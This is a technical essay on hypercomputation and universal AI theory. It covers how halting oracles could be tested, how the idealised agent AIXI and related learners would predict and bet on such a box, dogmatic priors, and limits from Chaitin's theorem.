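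This does not show how to build an oracle. An experimenter who wanted n correct digits would have to shape ripples whose height shrinks faster than any computable function of n, and keep unwanted slopes below about 2^(−n). Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong showed in 2002 that a program can compute the wave if it receives the starting slopes as well as the heights. *Goedel and Physics* notes that the uncomputable cases also need a starting wave that is not very smooth. Boche and Pohl (2022) report in *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability* that no program can reliably recognise these cases.

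Another proposal concerns the spectral gap, the energy it takes to lift a material out of its lowest state. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) describes two-dimensional lattices of quantum particles for which deciding whether there is a gap is at least as hard as the halting problem. *Chaitin Phase Transition* (Purcell, Li and Cubitt, 2024) describes a lattice with an adjustable parameter φ that has a gap exactly when φ is at least Ω. Someone who could always tell whether the lattice had a gap could find the digits of Ω by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

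However, these theorems concern infinite lattices. The lattice of Purcell and colleagues encodes a computation that stops if it finds that φ is less than Ω, and a finite lattice has room for only a limited number of steps. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) reports an objection that the undecidability is meaningless because a computer can calculate the properties of any finite system of this kind. That goes too far, since physicists use infinite lattices to understand large samples, but a finite laboratory sample would not be an oracle. *Undecidability in Physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2024) surveys related results going back to the 1980s.

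General relativity may allow an endless computation to fit into a finite time. *On Physical Church-Turing Thesis* (Taranovsky, 2004) describes a scheme by Gábor Etesi and István Németi in which a traveller falls into a rotating black hole. The traveller reaches the hole's inner horizon in finite time by their own clock, while an infinite time passes outside. A computer outside searches for a contradiction in ZFC and sends a signal if it finds one. If no signal has arrived by the time the traveller reaches the horizon, ZFC is consistent.

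Taranovsky suspects that the scheme is unphysical. Late signals would arrive with ever higher energy, and in most models the traveller would meet a deadly singularity at the horizon. The computer would also need unlimited memory. *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) proves that spacetimes that allow such schemes are not globally hyperbolic. This means that the state of the world at one time does not determine everything that happens in them. Many physicists conjecture that realistic spacetimes are globally hyperbolic.

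Potgieter (2011), in *Zeno machines and hypercomputation*, considers a machine that takes half an hour for its first step, a quarter of an hour for its second, and so on, so that it completes infinitely many steps in an hour. It could solve the ordinary halting problem. But suppose it wrote a 0 before each search for a new pair of primes that differ by two, and a 1 whenever it found one. If there were infinitely many such pairs, its final output would be undefined. It also could not solve the halting problem for machines of its own kind. These limits do not make an oracle for ordinary programs contradictory. Ord and Kieu, in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, argue that a contradiction arises only if a type of machine can carry out the diagonal construction on itself.

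### What a test can establish

In 1958 the logician Martin Davis asked how we could ever rule out the possibility that extraterrestrial visitors would give us a device that computes an uncomputable function. In *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil quote this remark and consider how to test such a device without opening it. However many questions the testers ask, they get only a finite list of answers. A program containing that list could have given the same answers, so the list cannot prove that the device does something uncomputable.

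Checking individual answers is also harder in some cases than in others. The obvious check is to run the program in question and wait.

| The box's answer | If the answer is right | If the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Halts" | The run ends and confirms it | The run never ends; only a proof can expose the mistake |
| "Never halts" | The run never ends; only a proof can confirm it | The run ends and exposes the mistake |

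Testers could ask the box to include the number of steps whenever it answers "halts". Running the program for that many steps would expose a false "halts", so testing would reveal every mistake after some finite time. But that time could be far longer than anyone can wait, and the testers could never rule out all mistakes.

Asking the box for proofs does not remove the difficulty. Leitsch and colleagues show that no computable function of a program's length bounds the length of the shortest proof that the program halts. If one did, a computer could decide whether the program halts by checking every proof up to that length. For programs that never halt, no formal theory has all the proofs. They suggest testing the box on questions that people have already settled. One wrong answer would refute the claim that it is a halting oracle. If it answered every question correctly, and took no longer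 on those with difficult proofs, it would at least seem to work differently from a machine that searches for proofs.

### The debate of 2004

Participants on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list disagreed about how much such evidence could support. In *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation* (2004), Davis argued that assuring ourselves that a device is a hypercomputer would be "fraught with difficulty", because we can observe only finitely many outputs. Since known physics seems to offer nothing beyond Turing machines, he put the burden of proof on those who expect more. He accepted that the difficulty does not make such a device impossible, but thought it counted against the device's usefulness. In *Davis's reply to Ord re hypercomputation* (2004), Tennant suggested that if we cannot know whether a device is a hypercomputer, there is no fact of the matter about whether it is one.

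Davis's argument may prove too much. Chow (2004), in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, pointed out that it also seems to show that we can never know that an ordinary computer multiplies numbers, since its finite record would also fit a device that fails on numbers nobody has tried. Ord (2004), in *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, agreed, but argued that the real difference is that we can trace an ordinary computer's steps by hand, but not a hypercomputer's. Ord also asked whether we would still reject a machine's answers if the most powerful ordinary computers had found no errors in them for 1,000 years and physics that had been stable for as long explained how the machine worked.

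Chow replied that he would trust such a machine to some degree, but not in the way he trusts a multiplication he can check. If the machine indicates that a search for a contradiction in ZFC never halts, someone who thinks ZFC is inconsistent can take this as a refutation of the physics behind the machine. No experiment would show whether the physics or the sceptic was wrong.

Taranovsky (2004), in *Experimentation, Incompleteness, and Undecidability*, treated a similar case as a problem in probability. Suppose we are 90% confident that a strong set theory is consistent and, independently, 89% confident in the physical theory behind the box. If the physical theory is true, the box answers correctly with probability 0.99, and otherwise with probability 0.5. If the box then answers that the search for a contradiction in the set theory never halts, Bayes's rule raises our confidence in the set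 theory to about 99.2% and in the physical theory to about 93.5%. Each supports the other because we would expect this answer if both were true.

This calculation answers Chow's question about what one should learn from the box, though it does not give the kind of certainty he asked for. The physical theory only has to make a correct answer likely for the question at hand, not guarantee that the box is always right, so a theory of a more limited device would work as well.

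### An oracle for short questions

In *Crystal Ball Theory* (2004), the mathematician Harvey Friedman imagined that aliens leave a crystal ball in the Nevada desert that takes any Turing machine with at most 100 instructions and reports whether it halts on an empty tape. The aliens guarantee only the first 1,000 answers. Davis (2004), in *Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"*, agreed that the 100-instruction limit removes the conceptual problems. But he doubted that the crystal ball could prove Goldbach's conjecture to anyone's satisfaction by reporting that a search for a counterexample never halts.

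Chow then imagined other aliens, who warn us that the crystal ball is a fraud and contains only answers that people can check. Friedman's remedy was to choose the test questions at random. In one of his scenarios, mathematicians settle about 100 randomly chosen cases of a difficult problem, each after about a century of work, and the crystal ball is right every time. A ball that was right in only 95% of such cases would have about a 0.6% chance of passing all 100 tests. The test therefore gives strong evidence that the ball is reliable on this kind of question, even if nobody understands how it works. This evidence does not extend to kinds of question that mathematicians cannot settle at all.

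The problems mathematicians can settle also change with time. Taranovsky imagined a physical theory that would resolve problems unsolved in 2004, such as the Riemann hypothesis. Once mathematicians settle such a problem themselves, they can check the answer the box gave years earlier.

A limited oracle is compatible with the view that every physical process is computable. Taranovsky explained that anyone who knew which halting machine of the permitted size runs longest could do the oracle's job with an ordinary computer, just as they could with the busy beaver numbers. Testing a full oracle, Taranovsky added in *On Hypercomputation* (2004), would require questions longer than the number of atoms in the universe. Chow eventually accepted that repeated tests could support belief in a hypercomputer, as they do for other theoretical claims. But he noted that the usual proposals work only if their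 physics holds without limit, and experience suggests that every physical theory breaks down somewhere.

### Catching an impostor by questioning

Chow also doubted that any finite certificate of non-halting could let a checker catch impostors with high probability. Complexity theorists have since found something close to one, in which the checker questions whoever makes the claim.

As a simpler example, suppose a respondent claims that two networks have different structures, so that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one network, relabels its points at random, and asks which network it came from. If the claim is true, a sufficiently able respondent can always tell. If it is false, the relabelled network could equally well have come from either, so the respondent has to guess and has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

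A checker can do more with two respondents who cannot communicate, by comparing their answers. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) showed in *MIP\* = RE* that if the respondents share quantum entanglement, a fast checker can use this method to confirm that a program halts without running it. Lin (2025) proved a matching result for programs that never halt in *MIPco = coRE*, using a more general mathematical model of entanglement. In Lin's test, the respondents can pass every time if the program runs forever, but every strategy passes less than half the time if it halts. An impostor would therefore have less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

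Chow's doubt was therefore mistaken about what is mathematically possible. But the respondents in Lin's theorem may need infinite entanglement. If a finite amount were enough for every program that runs forever, a computer could solve the halting problem by searching for successful strategies. Nobody knows whether nature contains entanglement that goes beyond what finite systems can approximate. According to Lin, the known game for detecting such entanglement has around 10^20 possible questions and answers, too many for an experiment.

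### What AIXI would believe about a box that is always right

AIXI's environment class excludes the full halting oracle but, for any fixed length limit, contains an oracle for programs up to that length. Such an oracle can store the first k binary digits of Ω. It runs all programs in parallel and adds 2⁻ⁿ to a running total whenever an n-bit program halts. Once the total reaches the value of the stored digits, any program of up to k bits that has not halted never will. The digits take k bits, and specifying k takes on the order of log₂ k more. For k = 1,000, a self-delimiting code for k takes 19 bits, so the oracle program has 1,019 bits plus its instructions.

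By dominance, AIXI's total log-loss on the box's answers is then at most about 1,019 bits plus a constant, for any number of questions of up to 1,000 bits, in any order. There are about 2 × 10^301 such questions. If the instructions take another 1,000 bits, AIXI gives the box's actual answer a probability of one half or less at most 2,019 times.

In Dai's story, the AI concludes that the free sample was right by pure chance. Suppose the scientists put 10,000 questions of up to 1,000 bits to the box. Coin flipping gives the box's answers a probability of 2^(−10,000), while the program above contributes at least 2^(−2,019) to the mixture. AIXI would favour the limited oracle over chance by odds of at least 2^7,981 to 1. At one question an hour, the limited oracle would become more probable than chance within about twelve weeks.

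AIXI would probably stop attributing the box's answers to chance much sooner, because the scientists can check only fairly easy questions. A device that runs each program for a trillion steps, and answers "never halts" for any still running, may fit all the answers so far and has a much shorter program. It fails only when the box answers "halts" for a program that runs longer. AIXI would then turn to devices with higher step limits, and eventually to those that hold digits of Ω. It would not need anyone to confirm the answers, because it predicts what the box will answer, not whether the answer is true.

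Another version of the program reads further digits of Ω from its input whenever a longer question requires them, so k need not be fixed in advance. Each digit it reads halves its contribution to AIXI's mixture, so AIXI's log-loss rises by about one bit for each bit that the scientists add to the maximum length. Allowing 1,001 bits instead of 1,000 doubles the number of possible questions but adds only about one bit to the log-loss. AIXI therefore treats the digits of Ω as chance, not the separate answers.

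### Where the belief that it is always right could show

A person who has watched the box pass every test may leap to the conclusion that it is always right. That conclusion covers questions of every length, whereas AIXI has to learn more whenever the questions get longer. One might therefore expect the person to predict the answers to longer questions better than AIXI does.

But someone who believes that the box is right still doesn't know what it will answer. The answers to 1,000 questions about whether the running total ever passes a certain fraction give the first 1,000 digits of Ω. Because Ω is random, every computable forecaster, even one certain that all the answers are correct, loses nearly 1,000 bits on them, apart from a constant that depends on the forecaster's program. AIXI's extra loss is therefore close to the minimum for any computable forecaster.

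The person could instead bet that the box's next answer will be right, whatever it turns out to be. Someone who has no idea whether a program halts may give "halts" a probability of 0.5 and "the box will be right" a probability of 0.99. AIXI's mixture cannot separate these two probabilities, because only one answer is right, and the probability AIXI gives to the box being right is the probability it gives to the box giving that answer.

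Whether this difference matters depends on how the bet is settled. If the bet pays unless someone exposes a mistake within a year, the result depends only on computations that finish within that year. One of AIXI's hypotheses is that the box is right whenever such a computation settles the question, and flips a coin otherwise. Its program is short and covers questions of every length, so the complexity penalty for predicting these answers applies only once. If a second oracle settles the bet, the result depends on how well AIXI can use one uncomputable signal to predict another. If the bet pays only when the answer is true, whether or not anyone finds out, observations may never reveal who won.

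The leap could, however, affect how much a buyer would pay for the box. A mathematician who wants true answers for their own sake could reasonably pay more than AIXI, which values only the rewards it receives. Even a buyer who cares only about rewards might outbid AIXI if the buyer wants to ask longer questions than anyone has asked before. For those questions, some of AIXI's hypotheses about the box use values for the next digits of Ω that are too high, so they run forever without reaching the required total and predict no further percepts. AIXI counts the missing percepts as zero reward from then on, so it may refuse to ask a question that a person would ask without hesitation.

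## Does good prediction lead to good decisions?

A buyer and AIXI may forecast the box's answers equally well, yet the buyer may want to ask a question that AIXI would avoid. M's log-loss guarantee limits how much worse its probabilities can be than those of a computable predictor. But the reward from a decision can depend on which of two nearly equal probabilities is larger, or on an action the agent has never tried. In such cases, a good forecaster can get far less reward than someone who follows a very simple rule.

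### A sequence on which M always guesses wrong

In the 2009 discussion, Dai proposed a game in which each player guesses the next bit and scores a point for every correct guess. A being with a hypercomputer works out which bit is more probable under M and writes the other one, so a player who always guesses the more probable bit never scores.

A player who always says 0 scores whenever M favours 1, which happens infinitely often. If M favoured 0 from some round on, every later bit would be 1, so the sequence would be computable and M would learn to favour 1, a contradiction.

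A player who always says 0 scores about half the time. M gives each bit that occurs a probability of at most one half, so it gives the first n bits together a probability of at most 2^(−n). By Levin's condition, the sequence is random with respect to a fair coin, and in the long run half of its bits are 0. Over a million rounds, the player who always says 0 scores about 500,000 and M scores nothing. Dai cited limits that Hutter had proved on the number of M's wrong guesses, but those proofs assume a computable source.

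Yudkowsky replied that M's probabilities would get closer and closer to one half, so that M would lose only a finite amount to someone who treated the bits as coin flips. A short calculation confirms this. Let M give the bit that occurs in round t a probability of ½ − d_t. The log-loss in that round is

−log₂(½ − d_t) = 1 − log₂(1 − 2d_t) ≥ 1 + 2d_t / ln 2.

Coin flipping loses exactly 1 bit per round, and M's total loss exceeds coin flipping's total by at most c bits, where c is the length of a program for coin flipping. The d_t therefore add up to at most ½ ln 2 · c, which is about 35 if c is 100. In that case, M gives the correct bit a probability below 0.49 at most about 3,500 times in the endless sequence.

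Both were right about their own scoring rules. M soon assigns the two guesses almost the same chance of success, so by its estimate the player's choice hardly matters. The choice does matter, because the being always rules out the guess M rates as slightly more likely to succeed. Yudkowsky objected that this opponent is strictly more intelligent than the player and asked for a more natural case.

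### Bets on busy-beaver numbers

Dai's second example has no opponent. The sequence consists of BB(1) ones and a 0, then BB(2) ones and a 0, then BB(4) ones and a 0, with the number of states doubling each time. The first three runs of ones have lengths 1, 6 and 107. In each round the player bets on 0 or 1. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the bit is 0 and nothing otherwise, while a bet on 1 pays 2^(−100) whatever the bit is.

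A person who knows how the sequence works should bet on 1 nearly every time. The fourth run has BB(8) ones, so many more than 2^100 that the tiny payments for betting on 1 add up to far more than the single payment of 1 for betting on 0 at its end. A player who uses M bets on 0 whenever M gives 0 a probability above 2^(−100). Dai argued that this happens in every run, at places that can be described briefly in terms of the earlier runs, such as twice the length of the previous run. Once the runs are long, all these bets lose, because the next run ends at a place that has no such description. He concluded that the player who uses M does infinitely worse than the person.

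The conclusion does not follow from the places he lists. A program can compute each of these places from the data so far and predict a 1 there, and from some run on its predictions are always right. By the theorem of Lattimore and colleagues on computable patterns, M's probability for a 0 at these places tends to zero. Once that probability is below 2^(−100), the player stops making that bet, so each such rule causes only finitely many losses.

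M might still keep making errors for ever at places that no such program can find. A program can recognise all the ones. At the ith place in the run for BB(k), it searches for a k-state machine that stops after i or more steps, and predicts a 1 if it finds one. The program is never wrong, but at the end of each run it searches for ever. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether M must learn patterns of this kind, so Dai's infinite loss remains unproved.

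We can bound how fast the loss grows. Each wrong bet on 0 loses 2^(−100), which is less than the probability M gave to 0 in that round. Over the ones in a run, those probabilities add up to at most ln 2 times M's log-loss on the same ones. M's mixture includes a hypothesis that copies M until n zeros have appeared and predicts only ones after that. Specifying this hypothesis takes K(n) bits plus a constant, so M's log-loss on the ones of the next run is at most K(n) plus that constant. For the thousandth run, K(n) is at most about 21 bits. If the constant is 100 bits, the player loses at most about 84 in that run, while the person who bets on 1 collects 2^(−100) · BB(2^999). Even if the loss grows without limit, its share of the winnings goes to zero.

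Dai expected the objection that the losses become too rare, and proposed a sequence with shorter runs, in which the length of each new run is the smallest number whose complexity, given the earlier lengths, exceeds 100 bits. But this change removes the advantage of betting on 1. A halting probability is less than 1, so fewer than 2^100 programs of 100 bits or fewer halt, and no run can be longer than 2^100. Betting on 1 throughout a run therefore earns at most about 1, while betting on 0 throughout earns exactly 1.

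Raising the threshold to 1,000 bits without changing the payments repairs the example. The runs are then far longer than 2^100 rounds, but never longer than 2^1,000. Whether the player who uses M keeps losing depends on the same open question because, as before, the program that recognises the ones has to search forever at the end of each run. If M does not learn the pattern, the losses no longer have to keep getting rarer.

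Dai also pointed out that a person can act on probabilities that no program can compute. Someone who believes the next bit is 0 with probability 1/BB(100) and would win BB(101) for guessing it correctly can tell that the expected win is more than 1 without knowing either number. The log-loss guarantee is little help with such payments, because a tiny error in a probability matters when the payment is enormous. AIXI avoids this problem because its rewards lie between 0 and 1.

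### Guessing at random

On Dai's first sequence, a player could guess each bit with the probability M gives it. The expected score over a million rounds would be at least about 499,965, which is half a million minus the 35 calculated above. But on a sequence where 70% of the bits are 1 and there is no further pattern, this method is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), whereas always guessing 1 is right 70%.

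A better method comes from prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning in which a learner combines the recommendations of many strategies, called experts. The learner aims for low regret, which is the difference between its total loss and that of the best expert. Hutter and Poland (2005) explain in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader* that an adversary can give any deterministic learner the maximum loss, so the learner has to randomise.

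Following whichever expert has done best so far is not enough. Suppose that one expert's losses are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and another's are ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. From the second round on, the current leader always loses the next round, although each expert loses only about half the time. Hutter and Poland's learner adds a penalty for complexity to each expert's past loss, subtracts a random amount, and follows the expert with the lowest total. The influence of the random amounts shrinks relative to the accumulated losses as the game goes on. Over T rounds, with losses between 0 and 1, the learner's expected loss satisfies

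expected loss ≤ loss of expert i + √T · (k_i + 2), for every expert i,

where k_i is the expert's complexity, measured so that the weights e^(−k_i) add up to at most 1.

This holds for every sequence, whether or not a program can produce it. Take two experts, "always 0" and "always 1", with equal weights, so each has k = ln 2. Over a million rounds, the regret is at most about 2,693. One of the two experts is right at least half the time, so the learner expects at least 497,307 correct guesses, even against the being with the hypercomputer. The being may even see the learner's past guesses if the learner draws new random amounts in every round, but it must not be able to foresee the next draw.

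The guarantee is weaker than the one for log-loss. An expert with a 1,000-bit program has k = 693, so the bound allows about 695,000 extra wrong guesses in a million rounds, which is too many to be useful. A more elaborate learner that groups the experts by complexity reduces this to about 90,000. For log-loss, the corresponding bound is 1,000 bits in total. The difference arises partly because a player must guess 0 or 1, while a forecaster can state a probability in between. Hutter and Poland note that if the loss is the distance between the stated number and the bit, the learner can state an average of the experts' predictions and needs no randomness.

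In *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, Poland and Hutter (2005) take all programs as experts and weight each by 2^(−length). Their learner observes only the loss of the expert it follows, so it must sometimes try others. At step t it does so with probability t^(−1/4), which is 1/10 at step 10,000. In the long run, its average loss is no higher than that of any computable strategy on the actual history. Limiting each program's running time, say to 2^t operations at step t, makes the learner computable, and the guarantee still holds against all strategies that run within the limit. A computer with a source of random bits can thus score about half the time on Dai's sequence, where M scores nothing.

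The learner may take a very long time to get there. The bound on total regret includes the expert's weight to the power −22, so a good strategy with a 500-bit program contributes a term of about 2^11,000. Poland and Hutter also expect learning to be slow in practice, because the learner keeps spending time on experts it has already found to be bad.

### When actions change the world

The words "on the actual history" matter when the environment reacts to the agent's actions. Poland and Hutter imagine two experts, one that always prays and one that always curses. The agent starts in heaven, and a single curse sends it to hell for ever. After that, following the praying expert earns nothing either, so the learner has no regret, although it would have done far better by never cursing. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* uses a similar example to explain why the experts have to be compared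 in the learner's actual situation.

Less drastic reactions need a different remedy. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who plays tit for tat copies the agent's previous move. Defecting always looks better over a single round, but steady cooperation brings more reward over many. Poland and Hutter's learner therefore lets each chosen expert act for longer and longer stretches, so that the benefits of cooperation have time to show. This works when a good strategy can repair the situation within a fixed number of steps. But if an agent in hell at time t must pray t times in a row to escape, the learner's experiments almost surely leave it there.

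AIXI does not randomise, because choosing randomly between two actions never has a higher expected reward than choosing the better one. An environment with two actions can exploit this by computing which one AIXI would take after the current history, then giving a reward of 1 if the agent takes the other and 0 otherwise. AIXI never receives any reward, while an agent that flips a coin receives an average of one half per step. The environment in effect contains AIXI, and it lies outside AIXI's class because it always produces an output and no program computes AIXI's actions.

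AIXI nevertheless predicts its percepts almost perfectly. Every percept is a reward of 0, and a short program can generate that sequence. If the program has 100 bits, AIXI's total log-loss over the endless game is at most about 100 bits. The immediate rewards it expects from the actions it takes then sum to at most about 69, so they converge to 0. Its estimate of the future reward it could get by acting optimally also converges to 0. AIXI becomes convinced that neither action will ever earn a reward, although at every step the action it didn't take would have given it the full reward.

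### Actions that AIXI never tries

AIXI can miss rewards even when nothing opposes it. Its predictions become accurate only for the actions it takes, so its prior may continue to determine what it expects from other actions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how serious this can be by constructing a "dogmatic prior".

Suppose that an agent lives next to a halting box. It can earn 0.1 per step from routine work, or 1 per step by consulting the box and using the answers. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture, and let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent sticks to routine work, but pays nothing for ever after the first departure. The new prior is

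ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ.

ν and ξ make the same predictions about routine work, so evidence from that work never changes their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, ν keeps 99% of the probability. Consulting the box yields no reward under ν and at most 1 per step under ξ, so its expected reward is at most 0.0099 per step, compared with about 0.1 for routine work. The agent therefore never consults the box unless its expected reward from routine work falls to about 0.01.

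ξ′ predicts almost as well as ξ. It always assigns at least 0.005 times the probability that ξ does, so its total log-loss on any data is at most 7.6 bits higher. A difference that is negligible for prediction can therefore make an agent lose nine tenths of the reward available to it, forever.

Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy and any ε > 0, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's expected reward is within ε of the policy's in every environment, including uncomputable ones. Under one such prior, AIXI would correctly predict only every third bit of a sequence, which is worse than random guessing. An agent that maximises only its next reward avoids this problem, because expected future losses don't affect its choices.

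Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the constructed priors are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural universal machine. They also show that Pareto optimality, which had earlier been proved for AIXI, is trivial because every agent has it. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. Every agent meets this condition because, for each one, some environments reward its behaviour and punish any other.

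One remedy is to explore more. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp sometimes takes actions only to learn from them. In every environment of AIXI's class, the average gap between its value and the best possible value from its current position tends to zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling as another way to reduce the problem. An agent that explored like this would probably try the halting box. However, BayesExp's guarantee does not cover a full halting oracle, which is outside the class. Leike and Hutter also warn that BayesExp must take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can even satisfy the guarantee by falling into a trap, since the best possible value there is low too.

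### What is the missing probability worth?

AIXI can also be reluctant to use the box because its hypotheses leave some probability unassigned, which it in effect treats as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter show how it could choose if it treated this probability as ignorance instead. The agent considers every ordinary probability distribution that gives each outcome at least as much probability as its mixture does. It values a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by the lowest expected reward under any of these distributions, which in effect assigns the missing probability to the worst possible continuation.

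The death and ignorance readings give different values in Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous environment". Action 1 always earns a reward of 1. Action 2 either earns a reward of 2 or ends the sequence of percepts, each with probability one half. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^(−t). An agent that always takes action 2 receives its tth reward with probability 2^(−t), so its value under the death reading is the sum of 2 · 4^(−t), which is 2/3. Under the ignorance reading, the agent is sure of at least 1 in total because the lowest possible reward at each step is 1. The extra reward of 1 at each step where the sequence continues adds the sum of 4^(−t), or 1/3, for a value of 4/3.

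| Policy | Value if missing probability means death | Value if it means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The death reading favours action 1 and the ignorance reading favours action 2. Under the death reading, the agent's choice depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. If we subtract 1 from every reward, action 1 earns nothing and action 2 earns 1 when it succeeds, so even an agent that expects to die prefers action 2. If all rewards are negative, death becomes attractive because it stops them. Under the ignorance reading, adding a constant to every reward does not change the agent's preferences.

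AIXI's rewards run from 0 to 1. With a lowest reward of 0, treating the unassigned probability as death or as pessimistic ignorance gives exactly the same values, because death and the worst continuation both give no reward. Pessimistic ignorance would therefore not make AIXI more willing to ask the box a long question, but normalising could. Suppose that AIXI's mixture gives probability 0.6 to an answer that leads to a total future reward of 0.9 and leaves 0.4 unassigned, while not asking is worth 0.6. Under either reading, asking is worth 0.54, so AIXI declines. Normalising raises the answer's probability to 1, so asking is worth 0.9 and AIXI asks.

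This need not make the agent reckless. In *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, an informal account of this work, Wyeth argues that missing probability often does not correspond to death. The sequence is most likely to end after histories with short descriptions, many of which have nothing to do with danger. AIXI could also expect its hardware to be destroyed without expecting its percepts to stop, for example by predicting that it will receive a blank signal its actions cannot affect. Such hypotheses keep their weight after normalising, and the agent can still use them to anticipate danger.

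Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason to assume the worst about what the hypotheses leave unspecified, though he mentions a possible technical one. A short program can behave as expected until a particular simple history occurs and then produce the worst percepts available. The mixture therefore already gives such outcomes considerable probability after simple histories. But an equally short program can produce the best percepts, so the same argument also gives some support to optimism.

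## What Chaitin's theorem limits in agents

Because AIXI counts missing percepts as zero reward, its choices can reveal facts that ZFC cannot prove. Suppose a questioner flips 6,000 coins, shows AIXI the resulting string x, and lets it either pass or ask for a search. If AIXI passes, it receives a total reward of 0.5. If it asks for a search, the questioner runs all programs of up to 5,500 bits in parallel until one of them prints x and stops, and then gives AIXI a reward of 1. If no such program exists, no further percept arrives. This environment is lower semicomputable even though it may stop producing percepts, so it belongs to AIXI's class of environments.

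An AIXI that is almost certain it is in this environment values the search at nearly 1 if K(x) is at most 5,500, and at nearly 0 otherwise. The search's running time doesn't matter, because AIXI discounts by the number of percepts. AIXI therefore passes exactly when K(x) exceeds 5,500. If a program that searches through ZFC's theorems takes about 5,000 bits, then by Chaitin's theorem ZFC cannot prove that K(x) exceeds 5,500 for any string x.

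The theorem does not limit AIXI, because its proof needs a program that lists an agent's conclusions and stops at the first suitable one, and no program lists AIXI's choices. Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* that an ideal agent should at least be limit-computable, since otherwise it could not guide practical research. Near-optimal AIXI is limit-computable, so a program can make a series of guesses about what it would do that eventually settles on the right answer. But someone looking for the first string on which AIXI passes could never tell whether the current guess was final. A program with a halting oracle could determine this, so AIXI would make mistakes in a similar game about programs that use such an oracle.

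Every computable agent makes mistakes in the original game. Suppose an agent's program, including everything it has learned, takes 3,000 bits and always reaches a decision. Another program can go through the 6,000-bit strings in order, run the agent on each, and print the first one on which the agent passes. If the extra instructions take a few hundred bits, this program is far shorter than 5,500 bits, so the string it prints has a complexity below 5,500 and the agent should have searched. The agent can avoid this mistake only by never passing, but then it waits forever on almost every string.

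Each program in AIXI's mixture has the same limitation. If a k-bit program prints only true statements of the form "K(x) > n", then n can't be much larger than k. But the mixture has no longest program, so for any n, some program in it reaches n while printing only true statements.

### AIXItl and the need for proofs

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI. AIXItl chooses among programs of up to l bits that run for at most t steps before each action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward. AIXItl uses a program only if it has a proof that the program's estimates never exceed its expected reward under AIXI's mixture ξ. Without this requirement, choosing the program with the highest estimate would favour programs that overestimate their reward.

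Before its first action, AIXItl goes through all strings of a fixed length l_P and keeps those that are valid proofs of this kind in a chosen formal theory. It then discards programs longer than l bits. At each time step, it runs each remaining program for t steps, sets the estimate to 0 for any program that hasn't finished, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter shows that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program that stays within the limits and has a proof. Checking the proofs takes on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) operations, or about 10^307 for proofs of 1,000 bits, and choosing each action takes on the order of 2^l · t.

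Incompleteness affects AIXItl because, as Hutter notes, some programs never overestimate their reward but have no proof of this. For example, we can modify an approved program so that at step k it also checks the first k possible ZFC proofs, and outputs an impossibly high estimate if one of them proves a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the modified program behaves exactly like the original. But a ZFC proof that its estimates are never too high would also prove that ZFC is consistent, so by Gödel's second theorem there is no such proof. AIXItl rejects the modified program but loses nothing, since it can still use the original.

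A more serious loss would occur if no program with the same good behaviour could be proved never to overestimate its expected reward. Hutter's construction makes this less likely than it sounds. A program's expected reward under ξ can be approximated from below, so a long enough calculation confirms any estimate strictly below the true value. A program can run this calculation before each action and give 0 as its estimate if the calculation doesn't finish, which makes the proof easy. AIXItl is limited mainly by time, because no computable function bounds how long these calculations take.

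In the game with the questioner, AIXItl can confirm that passing is worth nearly 0.5. It can confirm that a search is worth nearly 1 only if it finds a short program for x within its limits, and otherwise it passes. It doesn't need to prove that x is complex, because it compares only lower bounds on reward, and Chaitin's theorem doesn't rule out proving such bounds. It makes mistakes only when x has a short program that takes too long to run.

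### How complex a good predictor must be

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), the AI researcher Shane Legg asks whether a simple computable predictor could replace Solomonoff's uncomputable one. He considers programs that read the data so far and always halt with a guess at the next bit. A predictor learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. It may make any finite number of mistakes before that, and it has unlimited time and memory.

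For every computable predictor p, Putnam's construction gives a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of p's guess, so p gets every bit wrong. A program for p and a few extra instructions can generate this sequence, so its complexity exceeds p's by at most a constant.

A predictor can learn some sequences more complex than itself. One that always guesses 0 learns every sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, even one that begins with a million coin flips. But no simple predictor can learn all sequences up to a high complexity. If a predictor learns every sequence whose program has at most n bits, the sequence that reverses its every guess needs a program of more than n bits. The predictor's own complexity is therefore at least n, minus a constant.

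Legg shows that about n bits are also enough. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that never stop printing. A predictor with h built in runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed more symbols than the predictor has seen. It then takes the first of these, in a fixed order, whose output matches the data so far, and predicts that program's next symbol. Programs that eventually stop printing can cause wrong predictions at first, but there are only finitely many of them, and each prints only finitely many symbols. For n = 1,000, the predictor takes about 1,021 bits plus a constant. Nobody can calculate h in general, so the proof shows that such predictors exist but not how to find one.

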